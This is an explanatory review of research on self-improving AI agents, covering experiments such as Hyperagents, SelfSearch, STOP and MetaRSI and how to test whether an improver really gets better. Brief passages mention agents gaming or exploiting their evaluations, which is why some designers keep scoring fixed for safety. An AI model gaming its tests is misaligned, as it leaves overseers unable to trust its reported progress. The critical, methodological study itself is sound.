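With only five runs, each interval spans the scores from the worst run to the best. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which draws five results at random from the five runs, with repeats allowed, and takes their median. It does this 1,000 times and then cuts off the top and bottom 2.5% of the medians. The best run's score is the median whenever that run fills at least three of the five places. This happens in about 6% of draws, more than the 2.5% cut off, so the best score remains as the upper end of the interval. The worst score remains as the lower end for the same reason.

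Every run of the full system beat every run with a frozen improver, on both paper review and robot reward design. The gap was very large on paper review. On robot reward design, the worst full run scored 0.355 and the best frozen run scored 0.348, but the medians were further apart, at 0.372 and 0.213.

The score of 0.348, which appears three times in the robot column, is what the robot gets from the default reward function. That function rewards height, so the robot stands as tall as it can. Agents from the full system almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, while those from the hand-customised system often wrote ones that only made it stand. A difference of 0.024 between two medians can therefore accompany a visible difference in behaviour.

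### Why the frozen improver scored zero

The starting agent also scored 0.0 on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the form that the scoring program required, not because its language model was unable to judge papers. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the interface.

This makes the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 look larger than it is. There are only two possible answers, so blind guessing in the right format should score around 0.5. One evolved version accepted 99% of the papers and was right on 49% of them. So about 0.5 of the full system's 0.710 could come from giving valid answers, which leaves roughly 0.2 for better judgement. A human-written reviewing agent from an earlier project scored 0.630 on the same test.

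The edits that led to the best reviewing agent fit this account. An early edit gave paper review its own instructions and required the answer to be exactly "accept" or "reject". Later edits told the agent to be more critical, listed common reasons for rejection and split the review into two stages, finding weaknesses and then deciding.

The best frozen run scored 0.130, far below what guessing would score, so none of the five fully solved the format problem. Because they didn't get past that problem, we can't tell how well the frozen improver would have refined the agent's judgement. A modest difference in editing skill could produce most of the gap if it was enough to fix the format in one case but not in the other.

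The testing procedure may have widened the gap further. To save money, the system first tried each version on ten papers and three attempts at the robot task. If a version failed completely on either job, it was not tested further on either and scored zero on every task it had not attempted. An agent could therefore make useful progress on robot rewards and get no credit for it because its paper reviews were in the wrong format.

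Some of the full system's lead might also come from extra computation. Zhang and colleagues gave every version the same number of rounds, but an evolved improver could make more model calls within a round, up to a time limit, and even try several designs before submitting one. The frozen improver couldn't change its own procedure in this way. Zhang and colleagues suggest a comparison with equal compute as a natural next step.

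Even with these advantages, the full system's improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds. The experiment shows that an editable improver can take a program past a point where a poor fixed one gets stuck, but not that growth can continue without a plateau.

### A better fixed improver

The two versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine show how much depends on the improver's starting quality. In the original, the fixed instructions are for improving a coding agent that has failed to fix a bug. They are of little use to an agent that reviews papers, and the median was zero on both jobs.

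Zhang and colleagues then rewrote those instructions by hand. They included a description of the job and the code of the agent that performs it, and asked for changes that would help either that agent or the coding agent that edits it. The medians rose to 0.590 and 0.348. The coding agent could still change itself in this version, but the step for choosing what to improve remained fixed.

The full system scored higher than this customised version on both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test was a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on which system wins each pair of results and by how much. If the pairs are the five runs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and it requires the same system to win every time. A single loss, however narrow, raises the p-value to at least 2/32, or about 0.06, which is above the usual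 threshold of 0.05. A real but moderate advantage could therefore easily fail to reach significance.

The result weakens the claim that an improver must be fully editable to do well, though it doesn't prove that the two systems are equally good. People who understood the job could write a fixed step that came close to what the full system found on its own. The full system's practical advantage is that nobody had to write such a step for each new job.

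### SelfSearch

Freezing the improver has done much less harm in more recent coding agents. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself for ten generations. The same agent solves tasks and edits its own code. During the search, it reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, the commands and whatever went wrong, but sees no benchmark tasks or scores.

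Each search has two lineages that share their records. The capability lineage is used to find missing tools and procedures, and the adaptive lineage is used to find better ways to change course when a plan fails. Yang, Kong and Jo ran the search once with GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek V4 models, then tested the last agent in each lineage on 120 SWE-bench tasks.

They also ran the search with a frozen improver, so the starting agent made every edit in both lineages. In another version, the improver could change but had no access to the records. The following table converts their percentages into tasks solved out of 120.

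| Version | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 90 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Full system | 93 | 90 | 104 | 104 |
| Frozen improver | 88 | 91 | 99 | 102 |
| No records | 90 | 88 | 99 | 102 |

Across the two lineages, freezing the improver lowered the average success rate by 1.7 percentage points with GPT (4 fewer solutions in 240 attempts) and by 2.9 points with DeepSeek (7 fewer in 240). In the GPT adaptive lineage, the frozen version solved one more task than the full system, 75.8% against 75.0%.

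Such small effects can't be measured reliably with so few tasks. If an agent had an 80% chance of solving each of 120 independent tasks, its score would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/120), or about 3.7 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, because hard tasks are hard for both, but a language model's results also vary between attempts at the same task. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared two runs of an identical agent on 86 tasks and found an uncertainty of about plus or minus seven points.

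Chance also affects the searches. Yang and colleagues report one search for each version and model family, and the two lineages in a search aren't independent because they read each other's records. A repeated search might find a useful tool in the third generation, or might never find one. Testing on more tasks would measure these agents better, but only more searches could show how much freezing the improver usually hurts the results.

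Freezing the improver lowered the final scores by only a few points, but the total gain was also small. With DeepSeek, the full system improved on the starting agent by 5.0 points and the frozen version by 2.1, so freezing removed more than half of the gain. With GPT, the full system gained 1.2 points and the frozen version ended 0.4 points below the starting agent. If these differences are real, much of the small improvement came from the editable improver. The starting agents had less room to improve than the Darwin Gödel Machine's did on SWE-bench, because they already solved 75.0% and 81.7% of their tasks, compared with 20.0%.

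SelfSearch was also a weaker test of freezing. It ran for only ten generations, so a gap between the frozen and unfrozen versions that grows with time would have had little chance to appear. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, and its frozen version made its gains early before tapering off. The frozen improver in SelfSearch could also still read the records of earlier sessions, so it wasn't completely frozen.

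Those records seem to matter about as much as the improver's code. Removing them lowered the score by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* reports a related experiment in which a second improver that shared no code with the first received the same evidence about failures. Both improvers produced the same repair from the same sixteen failures, and replacing one with the other changed the final score by only 1.45 points, well within the noise. When capable models are given the same clear evidence, the code around them may not make much difference.

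### Permission and skill

When the improver is frozen, later versions of the program are no longer allowed to write the edits. Whether they also lose a skill depends on what the program does.

A coding agent needs mostly the same skill to solve tasks as to edit agents. Suppose version 40 of the Darwin Gödel Machine has acquired good tools for finding and replacing code. In a frozen-improver run, it uses those tools on its benchmark tasks, while version 0 still makes all edits to agents. If the experimenter lifted the restriction, version 40 could immediately use its better tools to edit agents, because freezing only stopped it from applying a skill it already had.

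SelfSearch provides some direct evidence of this overlap. While working on themselves, its agents developed tools for viewing selected lines of a file, and they then used those tools on about 40% of benchmark tasks with GPT and 34% with DeepSeek. But some of the skill of improving agents is specific to that work. The GPT agents also built a reader for the records of past editing sessions and never used it on a benchmark task.

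Removing a coding agent's ability to improve itself would require damaging its ability to code, so it would also fail its tasks. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children on SWE-bench lost basic code editing by accident, and the system discarded them. Discarding these children and testing the rest on coding, a closely related skill, protects the ability to self-edit. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a program lost the ability to improve itself but remained good at its job.

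Outside coding, a program can get better at its task without getting better at improving itself. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example from robot navigation in *Improve How You Improve*. A robot looking for a chair keeps inspecting the same room. The improver attributes this to the way the robot ranks rooms, and edits the navigation program to lower a room's priority after repeated visits. On the next search the robot chooses different places, but its views still add little new information. The improver had never checked whether the robot was looking from useful angles. In their system, the improver can add that check to its own rules, and its next edit changes how the robot chooses viewpoints. If those rules were frozen, it might keep adjusting the ranking, however good the robot became at navigating.

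In the frozen run in *Hyperagents*, the improver lacked both permission to change itself and the skill to make good improvements. It began with a one-sentence instruction and little ability to use the test results, and freezing it kept it from learning. Its score of zero on paper review therefore doesn't measure the effect of permission alone. In the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, people supplied much of the missing skill and left the step that chose improvements fixed, and the result was close to the full system's. In SelfSearch, a strong coding model supplied much of the skill from the start, which may be why freezing lowered the score so little.

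An improver can also be allowed to change itself but lack the skill to do it well. In STOP, which rewrites its own code-improving program, average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, according to *Dalek* (2026).

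## Do these experiments show that the improver itself got better?

When a program can edit its own improver, the improver and the rest of the system change together. If round 40 adds more to the score than round 5 did, we can't tell from the scores whether the improver got better or the system became easier to improve.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later improver seems better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good.

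Systems with the same score can differ this much because a score doesn't measure how close a system is to working. An agent whose only fault is writing its answers in the wrong format can score zero, and so can an agent with five faults that each spoil every answer. One edit fixes the first agent, but the second needs five before its score rises. A fair comparison of improvers therefore needs identical starting systems, not just ones with equal scores.

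An experiment can also miss a real improvement in the improver. Gains usually shrink as a system approaches the highest possible score, so an improver can get better while each round adds less.

### Why more runs of the same kind don't help

The possible combinations of system and improver form a table, with a row for each version of the system and a column for each version of the improver. Each cell contains the average gain when that improver works on that system. An ordinary run fills only the diagonal, one cell per row, because version 5 of the system always comes with version 5 of the improver. We need two cells from the same row to tell whether improver 40 is better than improver 5, so an ordinary run can't settle the question.

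Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that repeating the run doesn't solve this if the state of the system fully determines its improver. Whatever the results are, we can copy each diagonal value across its whole row to get a table that fits them exactly, but in which the improver makes no difference. In real runs, two different histories may lead to the same system with different improvers. But if a program changes its improver only through its own saved edits, its state comes close to fully determining its improver.

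A swap test compares two improvers on matching learners, so it requires deciding which parts belong to the improver. For robots, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes that both improvers start with a learner that has the same policy, memory and statistics for scaling its inputs. Each improver keeps its own update code, parameters and notes on past updates.

A frozen-improver run can't replace a swap test, because a reliable gap between the frozen and unfrozen runs shows that some change to the improver mattered, but not which one. One early edit might have taken the unfrozen run past an obstacle, with every later improver no better than the original. In *Hyperagents*, the frozen runs on paper review never fully solved the answer format, which is compatible with this explanation.

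### Progress from useless edits

Some apparent gains need no explanation in terms of improvers because they are only noise. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens in a search where no edit has any real effect. Each version's score varies by chance, and the search keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best so far. The search keeps proposal number i only if its score is the highest of the i + 1 scores up to that point, and the probability of this is 1/(i + 1). With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted edits is

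1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

About 2.9 of these come from the first 25 proposals and 1.3 from the remaining 74. The search seems to progress quickly and then slow down, much as a real improver would when running out of easy edits.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores also raises the recorded score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. The standard error calculated earlier for a test of 120 tasks was 3.7 points, so a search through 100 edits that do nothing could show a gain of about 9 points, even though the expected gain on fresh tasks would be zero.

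This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Most searches test every version on the same tasks, which correlates the errors and reduces the false gain. But the effect still occurs in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, a system that automates research on model training. When its developers retested 23 of its best candidates, 19 had original scores above the average of their later ones.

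### How often researchers run a swap test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng read the full text of 114 studies, of which 90 call their own system recursively self-improving. Twenty-six of those 90 claim that the improver got better. The table shows the most relevant comparison from each of these 26 studies.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical starting system, equal budget | 4 |
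| Earlier and later improver, identical starting system, budget not stated as equal | 3 |
| Changing improver and frozen improver | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the part that scores the results | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Twenty-three of the 26 report some related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of them. Only four include a swap test with a matched budget.

These counts depend on judgement. An independent coder who hadn't seen the original classifications agreed with them on the type of comparison in 81% of the studies checked. The search by phrase also missed work on similar systems under other names. But a few misclassified papers would not change the main result that most of these claims rest on the wrong kind of evidence. In addition, 66 of the 90 studies report only one run of the improvement process or don't report the number of runs.

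The four swap tests come from STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia (which learns to draw) and MASS (in which a model improves a team of agents). The later improver did better in three of them, and the results for STOP were mixed. The MASS result is hard to interpret because one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Scores in MASS rose when AI judges did the grading, but stayed flat on two benchmarks that grade by running tests.

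AIDE², which isn't among the 26 claimants, also ran a swap test. Its developers compared the research agent that the system had discovered with the human-designed one, using each as the improver. After three runs each, the two ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues ran the oldest of these tests in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They wrote a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the best one. They then gave the improver its own source code to improve. They tested each version of the improver on the same held-out tasks with the same starting solutions, so a difference in scores could be attributed to the improver.

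Applying the improver to itself helped with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, only three of the 25 runs led to an improvement of at least 3%. Performance with Mixtral, an open-weight model, declined more gradually, partly because most of its edits were small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt or adding documentation.

An improver can damage itself while appearing to work. In one failure, GPT-3.5 proposed replacing random strings in the code, with a low probability for each line. This often left short task solutions intact but broke the improver, so a test on short solutions would miss most of the danger. If each line had a 1% chance of damage, for example, a 20-line solution would escape unharmed 82% of the time, but a 200-line improver would do so only 13% of the time.

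The initial improver scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4 trying more ambitious solutions, such as training a neural network, which ran out of time. So a model's initial score didn't predict whether it could improve the improver.

### Moving an improver to a new task

*Hyperagents* contains a more demanding test, in which the improver works on a task that is new to it. Zhang and colleagues took programs from their runs on paper review and robot reward design and used them to develop an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent reads the problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, and predicts a mark. Its score is the share of its marks that match those of human experts.

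The researchers chose one program from each of five earlier runs, picking one whose descendants had improved a lot on it. Improvements that came many generations later counted for less. They then froze each program's improver so that it couldn't get better during the test, and gave it 50 rounds to produce new agents. The gain is the test score of the best agent it produced minus that of the starting agent.

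| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Improver and task agent | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |

This swap test compares moving only the improver with moving neither part, using the same simple starting task agent and the same number of rounds. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. By contrast, programs from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 on the new task, so working on other tasks does not automatically produce an improver that transfers.

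Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count *Hyperagents* as a swap test. Their census ended in mid-October 2026, and they describe the transfer experiment as moving both parts together. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 also reports results from moving each part separately.

The evolved improver seems to have learned habits that would be useful on almost any task. Besides using the score tracker mentioned earlier, it kept notes on which versions had worked and why. In one note from the paper-review runs, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced, and it recommended combining the two.

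But the size of the gain is misleading for the same reason as in paper review. The starting agent scored 0.0 on mathematics because it didn't give its answers in the required format. An improver that had learned to check for such problems could gain a great deal from one repair. Even the original improver achieved a gain of 0.560 in its best run with a transferred task agent. Much of the gap between 0.620 and 0.0 may therefore exist because one improver reliably gets past a single obstacle and the original rarely does. The more reliable improver is still better, but its advantage could be much smaller on an agent that already gives valid answers.

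As in the main experiments, the budgets were equal only in rounds, so some of the evolved improver's advantage may come from extra computation.

### The test of compounding

Self-improvement compounds only if improvers get better by growing amounts, so finding one better improver is not enough to show compounding. Chen, Zhu and Zheng would accept only repeated swap tests as evidence of it.

In a simpler experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the programs keep editing their own improvers for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Programs from the earlier runs reached a median score of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and programs that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not statistically significant, and the two intervals mostly overlap. Zhang and colleagues argue that even small gains are meaningful at this level because progress gets harder as scores rise. That may be true,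 but this experiment does not clearly show a gain. Even a clear difference would not have isolated the improver's effect, since the programs from the earlier runs also kept their task agents.

More likely, the earlier runs provided a head start. With its improver frozen at the original version, a fresh program made no progress in 50 rounds. When it could edit its improver and had 200 rounds, it nearly caught up. This suggests that an editable improver is useful, but not that each generation of improvers adds more than the last.

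In another experiment, they gave a transferred improver a grading agent that people had written. After 200 rounds of development, the agent's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The starting agent already worked, so the gain can't come from repairing a broken format. But they report no matching run with the original improver, which might have done equally well.

### MetaRSI

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, ran a swap test that avoids the problem of a broken starting agent. Their system, MetaRSI, can create training data, edit the harness and retrain the model's weights. A scheduler chooses which of these to do next and can also revise the instructions for each. At the end of a round, another component reads the full record and rewrites the scheduler's own instructions. That component never changes, so the chain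 of improvers still ends in a fixed part. The swap test uses one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in every role.

After round 1, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. In round 2, the original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver worked on the other, with the same budget and hidden tests. The updated improver added 7.2 points on average across four benchmarks, and the original added 4.9. Each figure is a mean over five runs. The updated improver's advantage ranged from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, to 3.3 points, or two problems, on a set of 60 competition mathematics problems.

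This is the right design, and the updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks. But the test covers only one model at one point in its development. The updated improver had also been revised using the record of round 1, so it may have learned what helps this particular system rather than how to improve systems in general. *Hyperagents* avoids that problem by using a new task, but its starting agent scored zero. A swap test that began with a working agent on an unfamiliar task would deal with both problems.

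Tan and colleagues continued both versions for five rounds. With updates to the improver, gains per round shrank from 7.2 points in round 2 to 1.4 in round 5. Without them, gains shrank from 4.9 to 0.7. Including round 1, the total gain was 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without.

Tan and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the totals widened every round. However, only round 2 compares the improvers on the same system. From round 3 onwards, each worked on a system its own version had produced, which brings back the problem of systems A and B. The updated improver's lead within a round also fell, from 2.3 points in round 2 to 0.7 in round 5. Its gain did grow relative to the other version's, from about one and a half times as large to twice as large, but ratios between such small gains are sensitive to chance.

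Between rounds 2 and 5, each gain averaged about 58% of the previous one with updates and 52% without. If those ratios continued, the total gain would approach about 28 points with updates and 21.5 without. The better improver would then raise the limit on the total gain but not remove it, as in the bounded series described earlier. Five rounds are too few to establish that the ratios would hold.

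Tan and colleagues also ran the system on six leading models whose weights they couldn't change. All six improved in each of three rounds, by an average of 7.3 points in the first, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. They tried only one improver with each model, so these results show that the agents got better but don't show whether the improver did. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a system can keep producing better agents while its update strategy stays fixed.

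### Would extra attempts have done as well?

Self-editing uses a lot of computation, which an agent could instead use to retry the task. Only 33 of the 90 studies in the census compare their system with an alternative that has the same budget.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method allowed five attempts per task. In some methods, the agent made independent attempts or revised its previous answer each time. In others, an improver revised the harness between attempts, either for all tasks together or for each task separately. In one condition, the methods had no access to the tests that decide whether a solution works. In the other, they could use the test results to guide revisions and select an answer. The table gives averages over three models, in per cent.

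| Use of the budget | Tests unavailable | Tests available, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revising the answer | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising a harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the starting harness solved about 68% of the tasks. When tests were unavailable, revising the shared harness gave slightly worse results than leaving it alone. When tests were available, nearly all of the large apparent gain came from having five attempts. The revised harness solved only 69.7% of the tasks on a single attempt.

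This comparison leaves out a possible advantage of a shared harness, which is that it can be reused on new tasks, while extra attempts have to be repeated for each one. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the harness was evolved. One task in 34 is worth almost three percentage points, so the test could have missed a small gain, but there was no sign of a large one.

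These experiments used a fixed improver and gave it only five rounds, so they don't test whether self-improving improvers get better. They do suggest that some earlier gains may be partly due to extra sampling. For example, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits added several attempts at each task. That edit is a real change to the program, but a person could have added the extra sampling without any evolution.

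Self-editing did better on unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 actions and tested it on 25 games. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when the agent could build up its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write its own skills and tools. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. The agents wrote tools to compare successive frames and mark routes, and in one game GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100.

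Wang and colleagues suggest that self-editing helps in the games because they are hard, differ from what the models were trained on and give detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a command-line tool and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

However, the 2,000-action budget limits moves in the game but not the computation an agent uses to write tools between moves. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on five longer games and simulations with a 12-hour limit, so time spent revising the harness counted against the limit. The advantage was smaller in these tests, with the average score rising from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

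## What do fixed tasks, tests and update rules limit?

An agent that can rewrite its whole harness still runs inside a larger system that it can't change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept this outer system fixed partly for safety and partly to stop the agent from gaming its evaluation. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may explain why the agent's improvement levelled off.

The table lists the parts that current systems usually hard-wire.

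| Hard-wired part | Growth it can block | Has anyone made it editable? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Skills that no prompt or tool can draw out of the model | Yes, for example in MetaRSI |
| Update rule for the weights | Better learning from the same experience | Yes, mostly in small networks |
| Task set | New skills once the agent can solve every task | Yes, with changing or self-generated tasks |
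| Scoring test | Qualities the test can't detect | Partly, with a fixed set of labels as a check |
| Rule for accepting changes | Edits that lower the score now but help later | In theory, in the Gödel machine |
| Choice of parents | Lineages whose value appears late | In a preliminary trial |
| Split between training and use | Lasting lessons from work done after training | Partly, by training during use |

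Changing the weights is slower and harder to reverse than editing the harness, but according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, it consolidates gains across many tasks.

Most models' weights also stop changing once people start using them. An exception is test-time training, which Chen, Wang and Qu define as updating the weights during use, in response to the current query or session. These updates last only for the session, so they don't fully remove the split between training and use. Changes to the harness, by contrast, can accumulate indefinitely.

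Some self-improving programs have relied on a person to decide which changes to keep. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as data and could rewrite and test them. But its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Without the user, it could still have generated new rules but would have had no reliable way to tell which were worth keeping.

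### Networks that change their own weights

An ordinary neural network's activations change with every input, while its weights change only when a human-written update rule adjusts them. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) built a network that changes its own weights.

This creates a counting problem. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, but it produces only 100 numbers at a time, too few to set each weight separately. Their network produces two lists and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. Two lists of 100 numbers therefore give 10,000 changes. In simplified notation, the update is

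W(new) = W + β(v − v′) ⊗ k

W is the table of weights, and ⊗ multiplies two lists. The list k selects what to change, v′ is what the current weights return for k, v is the replacement, and β is the size of the step. The network computes all four from W, so a change to W also affects how the network makes later changes.

The network now needs some pressure to change for the better. Kirsch and Schmidhuber supply it with a method they call fitness monotonic execution:

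1. Keep a pool of versions, starting from a random network.
2. Draw a version, favouring those with a higher average reward.
3. Run it for a fixed number of steps, during which it acts and changes its own weights.
4. Add the resulting network to the pool.

No outside rule calculates better weights. Better versions simply get more running time, and so more chances to produce successors.

The self-modifying network had to choose between two levers, only one of which gave a reward. It found the right lever after about 40 rounds, which was no better than hill climbing, a method that adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. The network learned faster than hill climbing on a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that their method had selected for useful ways of self-modifying as well as for good behaviour. In another experiment, the rewarding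 lever changed at random times, and the network adapted only if it received the reward as an input.

These problems are tiny, and the network did not set its own architecture, the form of the weight change or the rule that allocates running time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that rule is a minimal learning procedure written by people.

### Can selection improve every level at once?

Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, study this in a world simple enough for proofs. Each individual is a list of numbers, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, and its fitness is x₀. Every generation, each number grows by the value of the next one, plus random noise:

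xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + xᵢ₊₁(t) + noise

Fitness improves at rate x₁, x₁ improves at rate x₂, and so on. The last number changes only through noise.

Suppose A starts with the values 10, 1, 0 and B with 10, 0, 2. Without noise, A's fitness over the next three generations is 11, 12 and 13, while B's is 10, 12 and 16. If only one survives the first generation, it will be A, and B's later advantage will be lost. If both survive, B matches A in the second generation and passes it in the third.

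Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, selection favours these higher-order numbers if and only if more than one individual survives each generation. If only one survives, all later individuals descend from it, so when an advantage takes several generations to appear, no competing lineages are left for selection to act against. This is a reason for self-editing programs to keep an archive, since a program that is better at making improvements may also need several rounds to show better results.

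In simulations where two individuals survived each generation, fitness eventually grew roughly as tⁿ, where n is the number of levels above fitness. Fitness grew exponentially when the last number was also added to itself each generation, which doubled it. That result depends on this doubling and on a world where fitness has no ceiling and no change can break the machinery that makes later changes. Lu and colleagues say this exact form of self-reference is probably unsuitable for most settings.

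They also tested the method on forecasting, where fitness depends on how closely x₀ follows a changing target. For a target that grows as t², the average error fell from 7.5 with one extra level to 0.56 with three. For a target that rises in a straight line, the error increased from 0.00037 to 0.050, perhaps because every level adds noise. More levels of learning therefore help only if the problem changes in a way they can make use of.

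### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent from rewards, usually with an update rule designed by researchers. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a rule that a computer discovered instead, using the experience of a population of agents in many environments. The rule determines how an agent updates its behaviour and predictions.

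The rule rediscovered familiar quantities, but Oh and colleagues found that its predictions also picked out events some way ahead, such as large rewards or changes in how random the agent's choices would be.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper, the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also worked on benchmarks the researchers had not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, discovered from a more varied set of environments, did better than the first.

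The hand-written rules had limited these agents. The more varied environments also produced a better rule, so a narrow task set can limit how an agent learns as well as what it learns. But people still designed the procedure that searched for the rule, and an agent that uses the finished rule can't revise it. This is the level three described earlier, where a fixed improver changes the learning rule.

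Language-model agents can directly edit the code of a training procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to learned optimizers, in which a neural network guides a search for good solutions to a mathematical problem. One agent rewrites the network, its training procedure and the search method. A second agent edits both the first agent's instructions and its own. After 100 rounds, the system had produced optimizers that beat human-designed ones on three kinds of problem.

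Yu and colleagues kept the language model and the method of choosing parents fixed. On ordinary optimization problems, they scored the optimizer by the fraction of the distance it covered from the starting value to the known best value. This score can't exceed 1, so the test can't measure further progress on a problem once the optimizer reaches that best value.

### Learning with frozen weights

A network can learn something new without changing its weights. The neuroscience paper *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* describes an experiment with recurrent networks, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next. After each choice, the network receives that choice and its outcome as input for a single time step. Its weights stay fixed throughout a session of 500 trials, so they can't store what the network learns from one trial for use in the next.

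At the end of the session, an outer learning rule, written by people, adjusts the weights according to how well the network did. The network can do well only if its activity keeps a useful record of past choices and rewards. Over many sessions, the outer rule therefore favours weights that make the activity itself work as a learning procedure. The network uses this procedure from one trial to the next, although nobody wrote it.

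Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove more generally that, for any network that changes its own weights, some larger network with fixed weights and a memory gives the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The larger network stores the first network's changing weights in its memory and updates them there, much as a fixed computer can run a program that rewrites itself. The proof doesn't show that a particular model is large enough, or that training would find the right fixed weights. Without outer training, nothing can give those fixed weights useful values, which is why Kirsch and Schmidhuber's own method needs a network that can change all its weights.

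Language models do something similar when they use examples or feedback earlier in a text to answer what comes later, which researchers call in-context learning. The notes that the program in *Hyperagents* kept on its earlier versions probably worked this way. They changed what the frozen model did next without changing its weights. Frozen weights are therefore less restrictive than they appear, but the model can use only what fits in its context, and it loses what it learned when the session ends unless the harness saves it.

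### Tests that change with the agents

A fixed test can't distinguish between agents that all get the top score, and agents may learn to exploit the test's mistakes before they reach that score. Some kinds of work, such as writing scientific papers, have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems by evolving the evaluators together with the agents. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

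The search consists of periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents' work.
2. Meanwhile, the system evolves new evaluators and scores them against fixed labels, such as real decisions on papers or marks that people gave to proofs.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best new evaluator takes over if it scores higher than the old one.
4. The system then deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, and grades earlier agents again only when the search needs them.

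The epochs get longer to limit the extra work. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, a search of B evaluations repeats at most B + B/2 + B/4 + … = 2B evaluations.

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks with its own automatic tests, and added an evolving code reviewer to those tests. The resulting coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder from a search without the reviewer. The two searches reached similar results at equal cost, but only the one with the reviewer kept improving after that.

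This is the expected pattern if a fixed test was limiting the search. However, the new system added a source of feedback as well as allowing feedback to change, so an equally good reviewer that stayed fixed might have produced some of the same gain.

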